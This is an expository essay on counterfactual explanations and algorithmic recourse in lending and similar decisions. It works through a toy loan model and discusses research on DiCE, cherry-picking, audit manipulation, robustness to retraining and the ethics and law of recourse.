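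Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about incomes, bail decisions and two kinds of loan, requesting up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people. Nearly all the results were valid and distinct. Restarting an ordinary search from random points worked less well as the number requested rose. When ten were requested on the bail data, most of that method's results were duplicates or invalid. On one loan dataset, the numerical features in DiCE's counterfactuals varied up to eleven times as much as those from the other methods. The tradeoff was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that DiCE's average validity was 100% on two credit datasets but as low as 68% on hospital triage records.

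The researchers also tested whether a set of counterfactuals would help someone guess the model's decisions on similar inputs, using a simple program in place of a person. The program gave each new case the same decision as the most similar example it had seen, either the original input or one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, it matched the model about as well as LIME, which had fitted its simple model to 5,000 samples.

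This is weak evidence about people, and the rule can fail in the loan example. An income of 47 is closer to 52 than to 40, so the rule predicts approval, but the applicant would score only 35 and be rejected. Someone who knows that 52 was the *smallest* sufficient income would not make this mistake.

A set of counterfactuals can still show changes that a single one leaves out. For one defendant in the bail data, DiCE's results included both a less serious charge and being white. But three or four examples are a tiny selection from an infinite number, and λ₁, λ₂ and the distance function all affect which ones appear.

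### Nine properties that no method can combine

One can state the properties that counterfactual explanations should have and work out which methods satisfy them, instead of comparing programs. Amgoud and Cooper propose nine such properties, or axioms, for any method that takes a case and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a list of feature values.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
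| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same verdict get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every case with that verdict |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the listed values, and nothing else, always changes the verdict |
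| Novelty | An explanation contains only values the case lacks |
| Strong Validity | No case with the listed values gets the original verdict |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into this case changes its verdict |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that some of these can't hold together for every model and case. All seven of the conflicts they identify involve Success. A method that always gives an answer cannot also satisfy any of these combinations:

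- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of the conflicts are easy to see. A list can't consist entirely of values the applicant has and also entirely of values she lacks, unless it is empty. The loan model illustrates the conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. For each of the applicant's values, some replacement would still have left her without the loan. Her income, for example, might have been 39 instead of 40. Changing two or three values at once doesn't help, because they could all have been worse.

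The compatible combinations give five types of counterfactual. Two are "necessary reasons", values whose absence would change the verdict. In the example of the friend's outing, heat is a global necessary reason for the beach, and mild weather is a local one for the climber's trip to the mountain. The loan applicant has neither type.

The other three types are "sufficient reasons", values whose presence would change the verdict:

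- A global sufficient reason works for everyone. An income of 40 with no debt is one.
- A sceptical sufficient reason also works for everyone but contains only values the applicant lacks, such as an income of 52 with a debt of 6.
- A credulous sufficient reason contains only values she lacks and has to work only for her. An income of 52 is one.

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, give credulous sufficient reasons. Such reasons always exist, but there can be very many of them. Necessary reasons are fewer and more compact. For example, "it was hot" covers every change of temperature. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, but this does not help the applicant.

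The axioms don't determine which credulous reason the lender should give the applicant. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible lists of values, places the valid ones above the rest, and returns the top-ranked lists. Any such ranking satisfies these three axioms, whether the lender always puts debt first or always puts income first.

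### Who chooses?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024) found that data scientists often rely on ad hoc rules of thumb when explanation methods disagree. This may do little harm when everyone wants the same thing, as when a company is debugging its own model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) contrasts such cooperative settings with adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. For example, a refused loan applicant may want to show that the lender discriminated against her, but the lender would choose the explanation she has to rely on.

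According to Goethals and colleagues, a provider can get the explanation it wants without changing the model. It can switch methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gets a suitable explanation. Hiding discrimination is the best-studied motive. DiCE, for example, accepts a list of features it may change, so a provider can leave race off the list to ensure that no explanation mentions race.

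A company may also have reasons for choosing an explanation that are unrelated to a faulty model. It could tell rejected job applicants that they needed to know Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course. It could also suggest easy changes to people it likes and hard ones to everyone else. Although the loan model treats all applicants alike, a lender could truthfully tell some that they would get the loan if they paid off 6 of their debt, and tell others with the same figures that they would get it if they waited three years.

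*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not at the top of the provider's own ranking. In its example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so giving her the first one is cherry-picking. He could have avoided meeting this definition by looking at all the candidates first and then announcing a ranking that put his favourite at the top.

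The researchers tested whether an auditor could catch Bob. They ran a version of DiCE on census data and secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated ranking was by distance, an auditor who reran the procedure could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the stated ranking was by number of features changed, no problem was visible in the first ten cases, but a check of 100 cases found eight in which a better explanation existed.

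An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, has less evidence to work with. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run under the ban on sensitive features and one without it. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so its explanations looked better by this measure. This can happen because this version of DiCE stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and a narrower search may by chance find one that changes fewer features.

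### A model built to pass the audit

A provider that controls the model can go further and train it to produce misleading counterfactuals. A gradient search may stop at a low point that is not the lowest, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They trained neural networks together with a small fixed change to the input, called δ. A search that starts from people's real data finds counterfactuals about equally far away for both groups, so an auditor sees no unfairness. If the provider adds δ to the data of the group it favours, the search starts from a slightly different point and finds much closer counterfactuals for that group. In one illustration, δ adds half a year to a man's age.

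They tested four search methods on two datasets. The most extreme result came from using Wachter and colleagues' search on a model that predicted which American communities had violent crime. The average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. With δ, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about 20 times less. In the other seven tests, δ reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The manipulated models were generally about as accurate as ordinary ones.

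The closer counterfactuals existed, but the auditor's search missed them. An exact solver would not miss them, but finding the closest counterfactual exactly is intractable in general for neural networks. Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the advantage to 1.2 times in one test, but the model's accuracy was 75% instead of about 81%. Using fewer features in the search or a smaller network also helped. The attack assumes that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use, which is realistic if audit procedures are public.

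### Partial answers or no answer?

Brughmans and colleagues hold that every valid counterfactual is "correct", but that each simplifies the decision and gives different information about it. This fits Lewis's view that an explanation gives only part of an event's causal history. For example, if one investigator blames a crash on ice and another blames it on worn tyres, both may be right.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations made after the fact are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings, because they are so ambiguous that a provider can always pick one that suits it. Goethals and colleagues, citing this work, write that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally does not exist.

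A decision can have many valid counterfactuals and still have a definite reason. We know exactly why the loan model refused the applicant (it added up three numbers and got 28), yet she has infinitely many valid counterfactuals. These don't contradict each other, since it is true that 52 would have been enough and also true that a debt of 4 would have been. They conflict only if we treat each one as *the* reason, and nothing in the definition of a counterfactual supports doing that.

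But this defence doesn't answer the complaint about providers. Alice received a true, partial answer, and it was useful to Bob because it was partial. An applicant can accept a partial explanation if the person choosing the part has no stake in what she concludes from it. A lender does have a stake, so it needs a rule that determines which part to give.

### What a rule would have to settle

The lender would have to commit to the rule before seeing any candidates. Hinns and colleagues want the rule to specify the model, the search method and its settings, the ranking, the random seeds, the amount of computing and how to break ties. If the lender ranks counterfactuals by the number of features changed, the applicant's three single changes tie. A lender that broke ties alphabetically would tell her about her debt, and would tell every other applicant about theirs whenever changing debt alone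 could flip the decision. Hinns and colleagues take frequent ties as a sign that the ranking itself is inadequate.

Publishing all this lets an auditor check that the stated procedure produces the stated explanation, but not whether the lender first tried many other procedures without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on standard procedures for each sector, such as banking, and Goethals and colleagues also call for independent auditors.

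With only three features, the lender could avoid most of the choice by listing, in three short sentences, every minimal set of features and the smallest sufficient change for each. This becomes impractical with hundreds of features, because the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially. A rule for choosing which ones to report would then have to leave most of them out, but it could still require the lender to report whenever changing the applicant's race or sex alone would have changed the verdict. Checking this takes only a few extra runs of the model, if those features are among its inputs.

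## Does the explanation survive a change of model?

The applicant may need months to raise her income or pay off debt, and by then the lender may be using a different model. Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and training can produce different models even from the same data. Suppose the lender switches to a model that approves an application if

income + 2 × (years in job) − 3 × debt

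is at least 26, and that this model is exactly as accurate on past borrowers as the original. It refuses the applicant too, but it responds differently to the three changes that would have satisfied the original model.

| Application | Original score (needs 40) | New score (needs 26) |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 28 | 14 |
| Income of 52 | 40 | 26 |
| Debt of 4 | 40 | 32 |
| Five years in job | 40 | 20 |

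An income of 52 or a debt of 4 would still get her the loan. Because each year in the job now adds only 2 points, she would need eight years rather than five.

The two models also decide some applications differently even when none of the applicant's details change. The colleague who earns 36, has 6 years in his job and owes 10 got a loan under the original model, but he scores only 18 on the new one, which refuses him. Another applicant, with an income of 36, 2 years in his job and a debt of 4, scores 36 on the original model, which refuses him, and 28 on the new one, which approves him. The two models can still be equally accurate overall if they make their mistakes about different people. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but decide some cases differently. The set of all models about as accurate as the best one is often called the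 Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

### How often counterfactuals fail

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) computed counterfactuals for one credit model and checked whether other models with similar error rates accepted them. Two of the search methods looked for the smallest change, and a third looked for inputs that resembled real data. The third method's counterfactuals worked on other models more often in nearly every comparison, though they required larger changes. One refused borrower had been more than 90 days late with four payments and 30 to 59 days late with three. A smallest-change method suggested one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The third method suggested no late payments, which other models are much more likely to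 accept.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models of bail decisions on records from 1978, then retrained them on records from 1980. After retraining, 98% of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals failed for logistic regression, but under 1% failed for random forests, which combine many decision trees. When models trained on German credit records were retrained on a corrected version of those records, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 37%. Taking causes into account did not solve the problem, since 96% of causal recommendations for a random forest failed after retraining on the corrected records.

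Much smaller changes can have similar effects. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on each of six datasets. They then trained 100 more with one training example removed, and another 100 with different random starting weights. On German credit data, an average of 36% of the nearest counterfactuals (by Euclidean distance) failed when one example was removed, and 56% failed when the starting weights changed. On Taiwanese credit card data, the figures were 27% and 72%.

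### Why safer advice asks for more

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so a slight shift in the boundary can leave it on the wrong side. If the lender kept its original formula but raised the threshold from 40 to 41, all three of the applicant's changes would fail. Going further past the boundary leaves a margin for such shifts. Rawal and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that recommendations requiring smaller changes are more likely to fail.

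For neural networks, distance alone does not reliably predict whether a counterfactual survives a change of model, because the networks' boundaries bend, and moving an input away from one part of a boundary can bring it closer to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of the change to the input accounted for at most 17% of the variation in failure rates. Their method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. On American home loan data, this cut failure rates of 55% and 61% to zero, but made the average change to the input about 15 times as large.

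*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) proposes another method, ROAR, which lets the model's weights vary within fixed limits and looks for a small change that still works under the least favourable weights. Suppose the lender's threshold will stay at 40, but a year in the job may add from 3 to 5 points and each unit of debt may subtract from 1.5 to 2.5. In the worst case for the applicant, a year adds 3 and a unit of debt subtracts 2.5. She would then need an income of 59 instead of 52, more than eight years in the job instead of five, or a debt of 2.4 instead of 4. The required change in debt grows least in proportion, because reducing her debt also reduces the effect of a change in its weight.

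*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman and colleagues, 2023) aims for a high probability of success instead. The method assumes that retrained networks will, on average, give an input the same score as the current network, with little variation. It favours inputs that score highly and have high-scoring neighbours. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) criticises both sets of assumptions. Limits on the weights can include inaccurate models that no lender would use, so the advice requires more change than necessary. The probabilistic guarantee may not hold, because assuming little variation can exclude good models.

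A lender can also list several good models and look for one change that would get the applicant approved under all of them. Leofante and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks, and *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) also works with a group of models. Requiring approval from both of the lender's models doesn't increase the change the applicant needs to make to her income or debt, but it raises the time she needs in her job from five years to eight.

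*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much harder it is for refused applicants to satisfy many models than one, using German credit records, 24 linear models and a limit on the size of the change. Within that limit, 92.5% of refused applicants could get approval from a typical model, but only 57.2% could satisfy all 24 models with a single change. When the limit was two and a half times as large, nearly everyone could satisfy all 24.

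A recommendation that satisfies all the listed models may still fail with others. With the larger limit, 99% of Jabbari's recommendations for the German data also satisfied all of 50 further models, but none of those for another credit dataset did. *ElliCE* (2026) tries to cover a whole region of near-optimal weights instead of a list of models. In the same tests, it succeeded for 27% of people in the German data and 99% in the other dataset. Some of the older results are also hard to reproduce. When *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the experiments on ROAR and on Black and colleagues' method, only about half of the figures came within 15% of the originals.

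The extra effort falls more heavily on some groups than others. In tests on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that more robust advice directed people towards regions where good outcomes clearly outnumbered bad ones. These regions tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority, and gaps between groups in the effort needed for recourse generally grew.

Ganesh and colleagues therefore want lenders to share the burden of keeping recommendations valid. A lender could train k equally good models and deploy one that approves an applicant who followed its earlier advice. If each model has an independent probability p of approving the applicant, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. But the lender can deploy only one model for everybody, and the model that approves this applicant may reject someone else who followed the lender's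 advice.

### When many people follow the advice

Sometimes advice fails because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interviews, partly by their activity on GitHub. If the company tells rejected applicants to be more active there, some will use tools that post daily updates automatically. Activity then becomes a poor sign of skill, so the retrained model may stop using it, and the company may reject applicants who followed its advice.

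Advice is performatively valid if the best possible refitted model accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice, whatever share of the new data comes from such people. König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables, only two things can make advice performatively invalid. One is that the advice tells people to change an *effect* of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which is an effect of skill. The other is that the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if people are told to change only causes.

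A numerical example shows how the second, less obvious problem arises. Half of all applicants have a degree, and their autonomy is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are active. The model accepts everyone who is active, so it rejects only people with no degree and an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all follow the advice to get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. In the original data, 55% of people with a degree were qualified. Once a fifth of the data comes from people who followed the advice, that share falls to about 43%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one all along.

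Advice to change only causes is still safe if the hidden influences are drawn again at random before the next decision, as they might be if they depend on the day's weather. It is also safe if the influences stay the same and people's features reveal as much about those influences after the change as before, which is true when the influences add to the effects of the known causes. The example fails this second condition because GitHub activity reveals nothing about autonomy once someone has a degree.

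König and colleagues tested these results in simulations and on college admissions data. Improvement-focused advice, which targets causes, did not lower acceptance rates in any setting. Refitting the admissions model on data in which a third of applicants had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse lowered the acceptance rate for such applicants by nearly 80%. Because the researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, the tests show how badly such advice can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

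The lender could face the same problem if many applicants paid off recorded debts with unrecorded loans from relatives. A recorded debt of 4 would become a weaker sign that someone will repay, and the refitted model might refuse applicants with that debt.

### More approvals and more mistakes

Advice can get people approved and still make the lender's decisions less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that if a model makes as few errors as possible, its error rate rises when refused people move to its decision boundary, because good and bad outcomes are equally likely there. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. Refusing them all is a mistake in about 10 cases. If they make changes that actually raise their chances to 50%, and the lender approves them all, about 50 will default.

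In one simulated example, the error rate rose from 10% to 31%, and it would have been 50% if people had changed their features without changing their chances. On census data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38%, depending on the network and the search method. There were exceptions, including a set of decision trees whose error rate fell from 15% to 5%. Nobody can observe the outcomes of hypothetical changes, so the researchers estimated them with another model.

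Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate, but the error rate doesn't show how many more people can repay. Of the 100 applicants, 50 can now repay instead of 10, and all 50 get loans. Whether that is worth the defaults depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the theorem counts both kinds equally. The theorem also assumes that people stop at the boundary. If they all reached a 95% chance of repaying, only about 5 approvals would be mistakes.

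A lender that expects people to act on its advice may also move its approval threshold in advance. Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to 12 points without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender raises the threshold from 40 to 52, everyone who originally scored at least 40 can still get a loan, and nobody else can. Fokkema and colleagues show that in such cases recourse leaves the error rate unchanged and only creates extra work.

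### Yesterday's decision and tomorrow's

If the applicant waits three years and the new model refuses her, the original explanation was still true, because the model that first refused her would have approved her with five years in the job. It did not guarantee that a later model would approve her. Robust advice, such as aiming for an income of 59, may be more likely to hold under a new model, but it describes the original refusal less accurately, since 52 would have been enough.

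An explanation can be true of the model that made a decision even if it is false of another equally good model, though it might still report only an accident of training. Pawelczyk and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked of equally good models that explain the data differently, "how can we tell which one is correct?" *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a related worry, that such models can also give different explanations of the same prediction, which raises doubts about how far to trust them. Breiman, however, was asking how the data arose, while the applicant is asking about a decision that only one model made.

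The wording of the explanation affects how much of it depends on which model the lender happened to get. Both of the lender's models refuse her, and under both she would have done better with a higher income, more time in her job or less debt. But the figure of five years holds only for the old model, since the new one requires eight. The exact figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what the lender had learned from past borrowers.

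The accident matters more for the man with an income of 36, 2 years in his job and a debt of 4. The original model refused him, and the lender could truthfully say that an income of 40 would have been enough. But the new model would have approved him as he was. If the lender ended up with the original model only because of a random starting value, that value is part of the reason the lender refused him, and no counterfactual about his income, job or debt can reveal it. The lender could check for this by training several equally accurate models and comparing their decisions about him.

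## Is advice on how to get a different decision an explanation?

Wachter and colleagues had three aims for counterfactuals: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what would have to change to get the result they want in future. For the original applicant, one sentence may serve all three. If the lender tells her she would have got the loan with a debt of 4, she learns something the refusal depended on. She can also check whether the lender has recorded her debt correctly, and she can pay off 6 and reapply.

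An explanation can meet one of these aims and not another. If a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income, the applicant can contest the refusal as soon as she sees the figure, without understanding how the model uses it. If every figure is right and the lender's rule is lawful, she may understand the refusal fully and have no grounds to contest it. Wachter and colleagues noticed that a counterfactual might cite a correct fact that the person can't change, even when changing another fact would also have been enough. This was one reason they suggested giving people several counterfactuals.

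Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a harder case, in which a bank refuses a 65-year-old man a loan mainly because of his age. Their example has no formula, so suppose a lender takes 4 points off the usual score for each year of an applicant's age above 60. A man of 65 with an income of 50, 5 years in his job and a debt of 10 would score 50 without this deduction. With it he scores 30, and the lender refuses him. He would have got the loan if he had been 62, or if he had owed 5. Being told about his age helps him understand the refusal, and perhaps contest it, but he can't change his age. He may be able to reduce his debt, but if the lender tells him only about that, he will probably conclude that he has borrowed too much, and he won't learn that a man of 60 with the same finances would have got the loan with 10 points to spare.

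### Recourse as a recommendation

In the technical literature, recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing features she can act on. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien take this definition from Ustun, Spangher and Liu in *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022). A person can have recourse in this sense without being told about it. In ordinary English the word also covers appeals and complaints, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think the technical use may gain some ethical credibility from the ordinary one.

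Karimi and colleagues separated contrastive explanations from "consequential recommendations", which also require causal knowledge, but many researchers still treated recourse as a type of explanation that people can act on. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse is a recommendation and should be judged by different standards.

They argue that an explanation need not offer recourse. "If you were younger, you would have got the loan" explains a decision but gives no usable advice. The same is true of race. In tests on a simplified model built from the records of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people who have been arrested will be arrested again, race was often among the features whose change would have reversed the prediction. Other features can be changed only indirectly. A person can't simply choose a higher credit score, for example, but it may rise as she repays her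 debts.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also argue that a lender can offer recourse without explaining its decision. If age was the main reason for a refusal and the lender mentions only debt, the applicant gets workable advice but doesn't learn what mattered most. They call such a statement "epistemically misleading" when a lender presents it as an explanation, and warn that it can hide bias. A program that looks for recourse ignores changes to race and age by design, though an auditor would most want to see those changes.

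A counterfactual can sometimes both explain a decision and give useful advice, but Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say that explaining the decision isn't what makes it useful as advice. They note that Mothilal and colleagues judged DiCE partly by how well its results conveyed the model's decision boundary, which is a test of explanation. Advice should instead suit the person who has to follow it, as a film recommendation should suit the viewer, even if the recommended change goes far beyond the boundary. The best way to present the advice might not be a counterfactual.

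Two applicants with identical forms show why this distinction is attractive. Suppose both earn 40, have 2 years in their jobs and owe 10, but one has savings and could repay 6 tomorrow, while the other sends all her spare money to her parents. The lender should give them different advice, but it seems the explanation should be the same, because the model had no data on savings or support for parents and refused them both for the same reasons.

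Sullivan and Verreault-Julien base their standard of good advice on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are really free to do and be. This freedom requires resources such as money, qualifications and contacts as well as formal permission, and people differ in how much they can do with the same resources. On this view, "pay off 6 of your debt" is good advice for the first applicant and poor advice for the second, although the model would approve either of them if she did it.

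A pragmatist about explanation could deny that both applicants should get the same explanation. Harding and colleagues hold that an explanation should cite whichever of the factors the outcome depends on is most useful to the listener, so they would let it vary with what each applicant can do. On their account, a true counterfactual that someone can act on looks like an ideal explanation. But recourse isn't always the most useful thing to tell someone. The 65-year-old has to decide whether to complain as well as whether to repay, and he needs to know about the age deduction to decide whether to complain. A lender that tells him only what would help him reapply is choosing for him which use of the explanation matters.

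### Does true advice explain anything?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh consider the obvious objection that advice about debt still seems to give the man some understanding, because it is true and identifies something the decision depended on. They accept this on the least demanding accounts of understanding, but they think such understanding can be almost trivial. On their view, really understanding something requires grasping its core dependencies and not just its peripheral ones. For example, the moon's gravity has some effect on an apple falling from a tree, but someone who wants to know why apples fall when they ripen needs to hear about the weakening stem and the Earth's gravity.

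The core of a model's decision is hard to find in this way. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age had the most weight in their example, but in the version with numbers, age and debt each took 20 points off the man's score. Age stands out only when he is compared with other people. It fully explains why the lender refused him rather than a younger man with the same finances, while debt fully explains why it refused him rather than another 65-year-old with the same income and time in his job who owes 5. The charge that advice hides "the" main reason therefore depends on whom he is compared with, though in this case most people would have the younger man in mind.

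Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't claim to have a method for finding the core. They suggest, among other things, collecting counterfactuals for many people and keeping the features that matter for all of them. This would work badly here because the lender counts everyone's debt but deducts points for age only from people over 60, so the method would probably keep debt but might drop age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool, in which case they would use something else.

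The reply that true advice is a partial explanation therefore seems right in many ordinary cases. When the original applicant reads that a debt of 4 would have been enough, she learns one difference between refusal and approval. This information remains true and relevant even though the lender chose it for its usefulness. But she can't assume that her debt mattered more than her income or her time in the job.

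The reply works less well for advice about actions, such as telling her to wait two years and reapply. That advice works only because she gets annual raises, and her employer's pay policy played no part in the model's decision. To turn the advice into an explanation, the lender would have to describe the application she would then submit, with 4 years in the job and an income of 44.

### Responsibility and hidden assumptions

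Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object to what advice implies about who is at fault. They imagine a fire that spread quickly through a block of flats because the developer had used flammable materials, in breach of safety regulations. If asked why it spread, the landlord could truthfully reply that it wouldn't have if the tenants had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flats, but it is absurd as an answer, and it distracts them from the developer's breach, which might entitle them to compensation.

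The example is convincing about responsibility but less convincing about explanation. The landlord's answer is absurd largely because he had a duty to use safe materials, while the tenants had no duty to install fountains. If the building had met the regulations and a tenant had stacked cans of petrol in the hallway, saying what the tenant could have done differently would have been a good explanation. Similarly, a lender's advice to reduce debt deflects responsibility if the lender should not have considered the applicant's age, but it may not otherwise.

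Replacing advice with another statement about the applicant doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. "You were refused because you owe 10" directs attention to her debt just as much as "you would have got the loan if you had owed 4". Neither statement mentions that the lender chose a threshold of 40. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would allow explanations to include the wider social causes of a decision, such as the policing practices behind the arrest records that COMPAS uses, but a program that only changes inputs can't find these causes.

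Advice also relies on assumptions about the person's life. A teacher who reads that she would have got a loan as an engineer may face discrimination or be unable to pay for retraining. Someone told to clear $50,000 of debt may need many years to do it. Advice to cut "non-essential" spending involves a judgment about what is essential, and the person may disagree if it means cutting her donations to her church. These are good objections to bad advice, but not to a statement that the lender offers purely as a fact about its model, since "you would have got the loan as an engineer" can be true even if the teacher could never become one.

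Both explanation and recourse are open to what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result, sometimes without realising it. A company can hack explanations by deliberately cherry-picking counterfactuals, but also by sincerely trying to match explanations to what its customers want to hear, since that is also a motivated search. Recourse makes this easier because a designer can justify leaving out almost any counterfactual by saying that people couldn't act on it.

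Like Hinns and colleagues, they want designers to commit to a method in advance and keep to it, even if a customer dislikes the resulting explanation. They would also stop companies and users from browsing through counterfactuals to justify a decision, though they accept that browsing may help people find advice. The restriction on users seems too strong. An applicant who sees the results of twenty versions of her form learns more about the model than one who receives a single counterfactual from a method fixed in advance. The danger is mainly that someone else will see all twenty results and show her only one.

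### The case for recourse

The philosophical defence of recourse comes from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe them as regarding recourse as a "robust good", which brings benefits across many possible circumstances. Honesty is another example, because an honest friend tells you the truth reliably. Someone with recourse can likewise expect to be able to get a decision changed without relying on luck or another person's discretion.

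This matters because people make long plans in which one decision leads to the next. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, which she needs to take a better job, which she needs to support her family. If she is refused the loan and doesn't know how to get one, her whole plan fails. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that understanding also helps people plan, because it is useful to know which options are unavailable. For example, if the 65-year-old knows about the age deduction, he may apply to another lender instead of spending a year paying off debt, during which he would lose another 4 points.

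Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument gives lenders a strong reason to use models whose requirements people can meet, and to keep their word to those who follow their advice, even if the model later changes. It gives less support to any particular letter, because the ability they value covers many circumstances and a single counterfactual shows only one way to reverse one decision. The applicant would have more of that ability if she knew that each year in the job adds 4 points and each unit of debt subtracts 2, because she could then revise her plan when her circumstances changed.

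Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want every decision to come with an explanation meant to help people understand it. When advice would differ from that explanation, they would let lenders add it, labelled as a recommendation. This adds little burden for the lender and answers most of the complaints on both sides.

### Principal reasons

In the United States, lenders that refuse someone credit have to give the principal reasons, such as too little income or time in a job. Barocas and colleagues compared these reasons with counterfactuals. Principal reasons identify features that counted against the applicant, but they needn't specify how much would have to change or guarantee that any change would be enough. A counterfactual gives an exact figure that would have been enough, but can leave out features that counted heavily against her.

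Even under a duty to give principal reasons, which would seem to solve the 65-year-old's problem, someone has to decide which reasons are principal. One way is to find where an applicant lost the most points compared with other people. Suppose that applicants who only just get loans have, on average, 4 years in the job, an income of 42 and a debt of 9. Compared with them, the original applicant loses 8 points on her job, 2 on income and 2 on debt, so the principal reason is her short time in the job. If she is instead compared with *all* applicants, who average 3 years in the job, an income of 50 and a debt of 14, she loses 4 points on her job and 10 on income, and gains 8 on debt, so the principal reason is her income. A lender that can choose the comparison group therefore has some of the same freedom as it does with counterfactuals.

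They can also be useless as advice. For the starter loan described earlier, which limits income to 50 and time in the job to 4 years, a lender could give low income as a principal reason for refusing an applicant even though no income within the limit would by itself have got her the loan.

Some people have no recourse. Suppose a man applies for the starter loan with a debt of 14 that he can't reduce. Even with the highest permitted income and the longest permitted time in his job, he would score 50 + 16 − 28 = 38 and would still be refused. One calculation proves this because the formula is a simple sum. For a complicated model, a program has to rule out every input the person could reach, which a gradient search can't do.

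Ustun and others have worked on such checks, and on feature responsiveness scores, which combine the ideas of a list of reasons and recourse. A feature's score is the probability that a person could get the desired decision by changing that feature. Suppose the original applicant applies for the starter loan, and we count only whole units and treat every change open to her as equally likely. She could reduce her debt to any of ten values, from 9 down to 0, and five of them would get her the loan, so debt has a score of 1/2. Income and time in the job score 0. A lender that listed its reasons by these scores would not lead her to raise her income in vain.

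But the scores describe what a person can do, which may differ from what counted against her in the model's decision. The 65-year-old's age would score 0 because he can't get younger, although it lowered his total by 20 points. The scores also treat each feature separately, so they don't show that an income of 50 and two more years in the job would together be enough.

### What European law requires

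Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues believed that this covered only general information about how a system works, and that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They offered counterfactuals partly as a voluntary way to do more than the regulation required.

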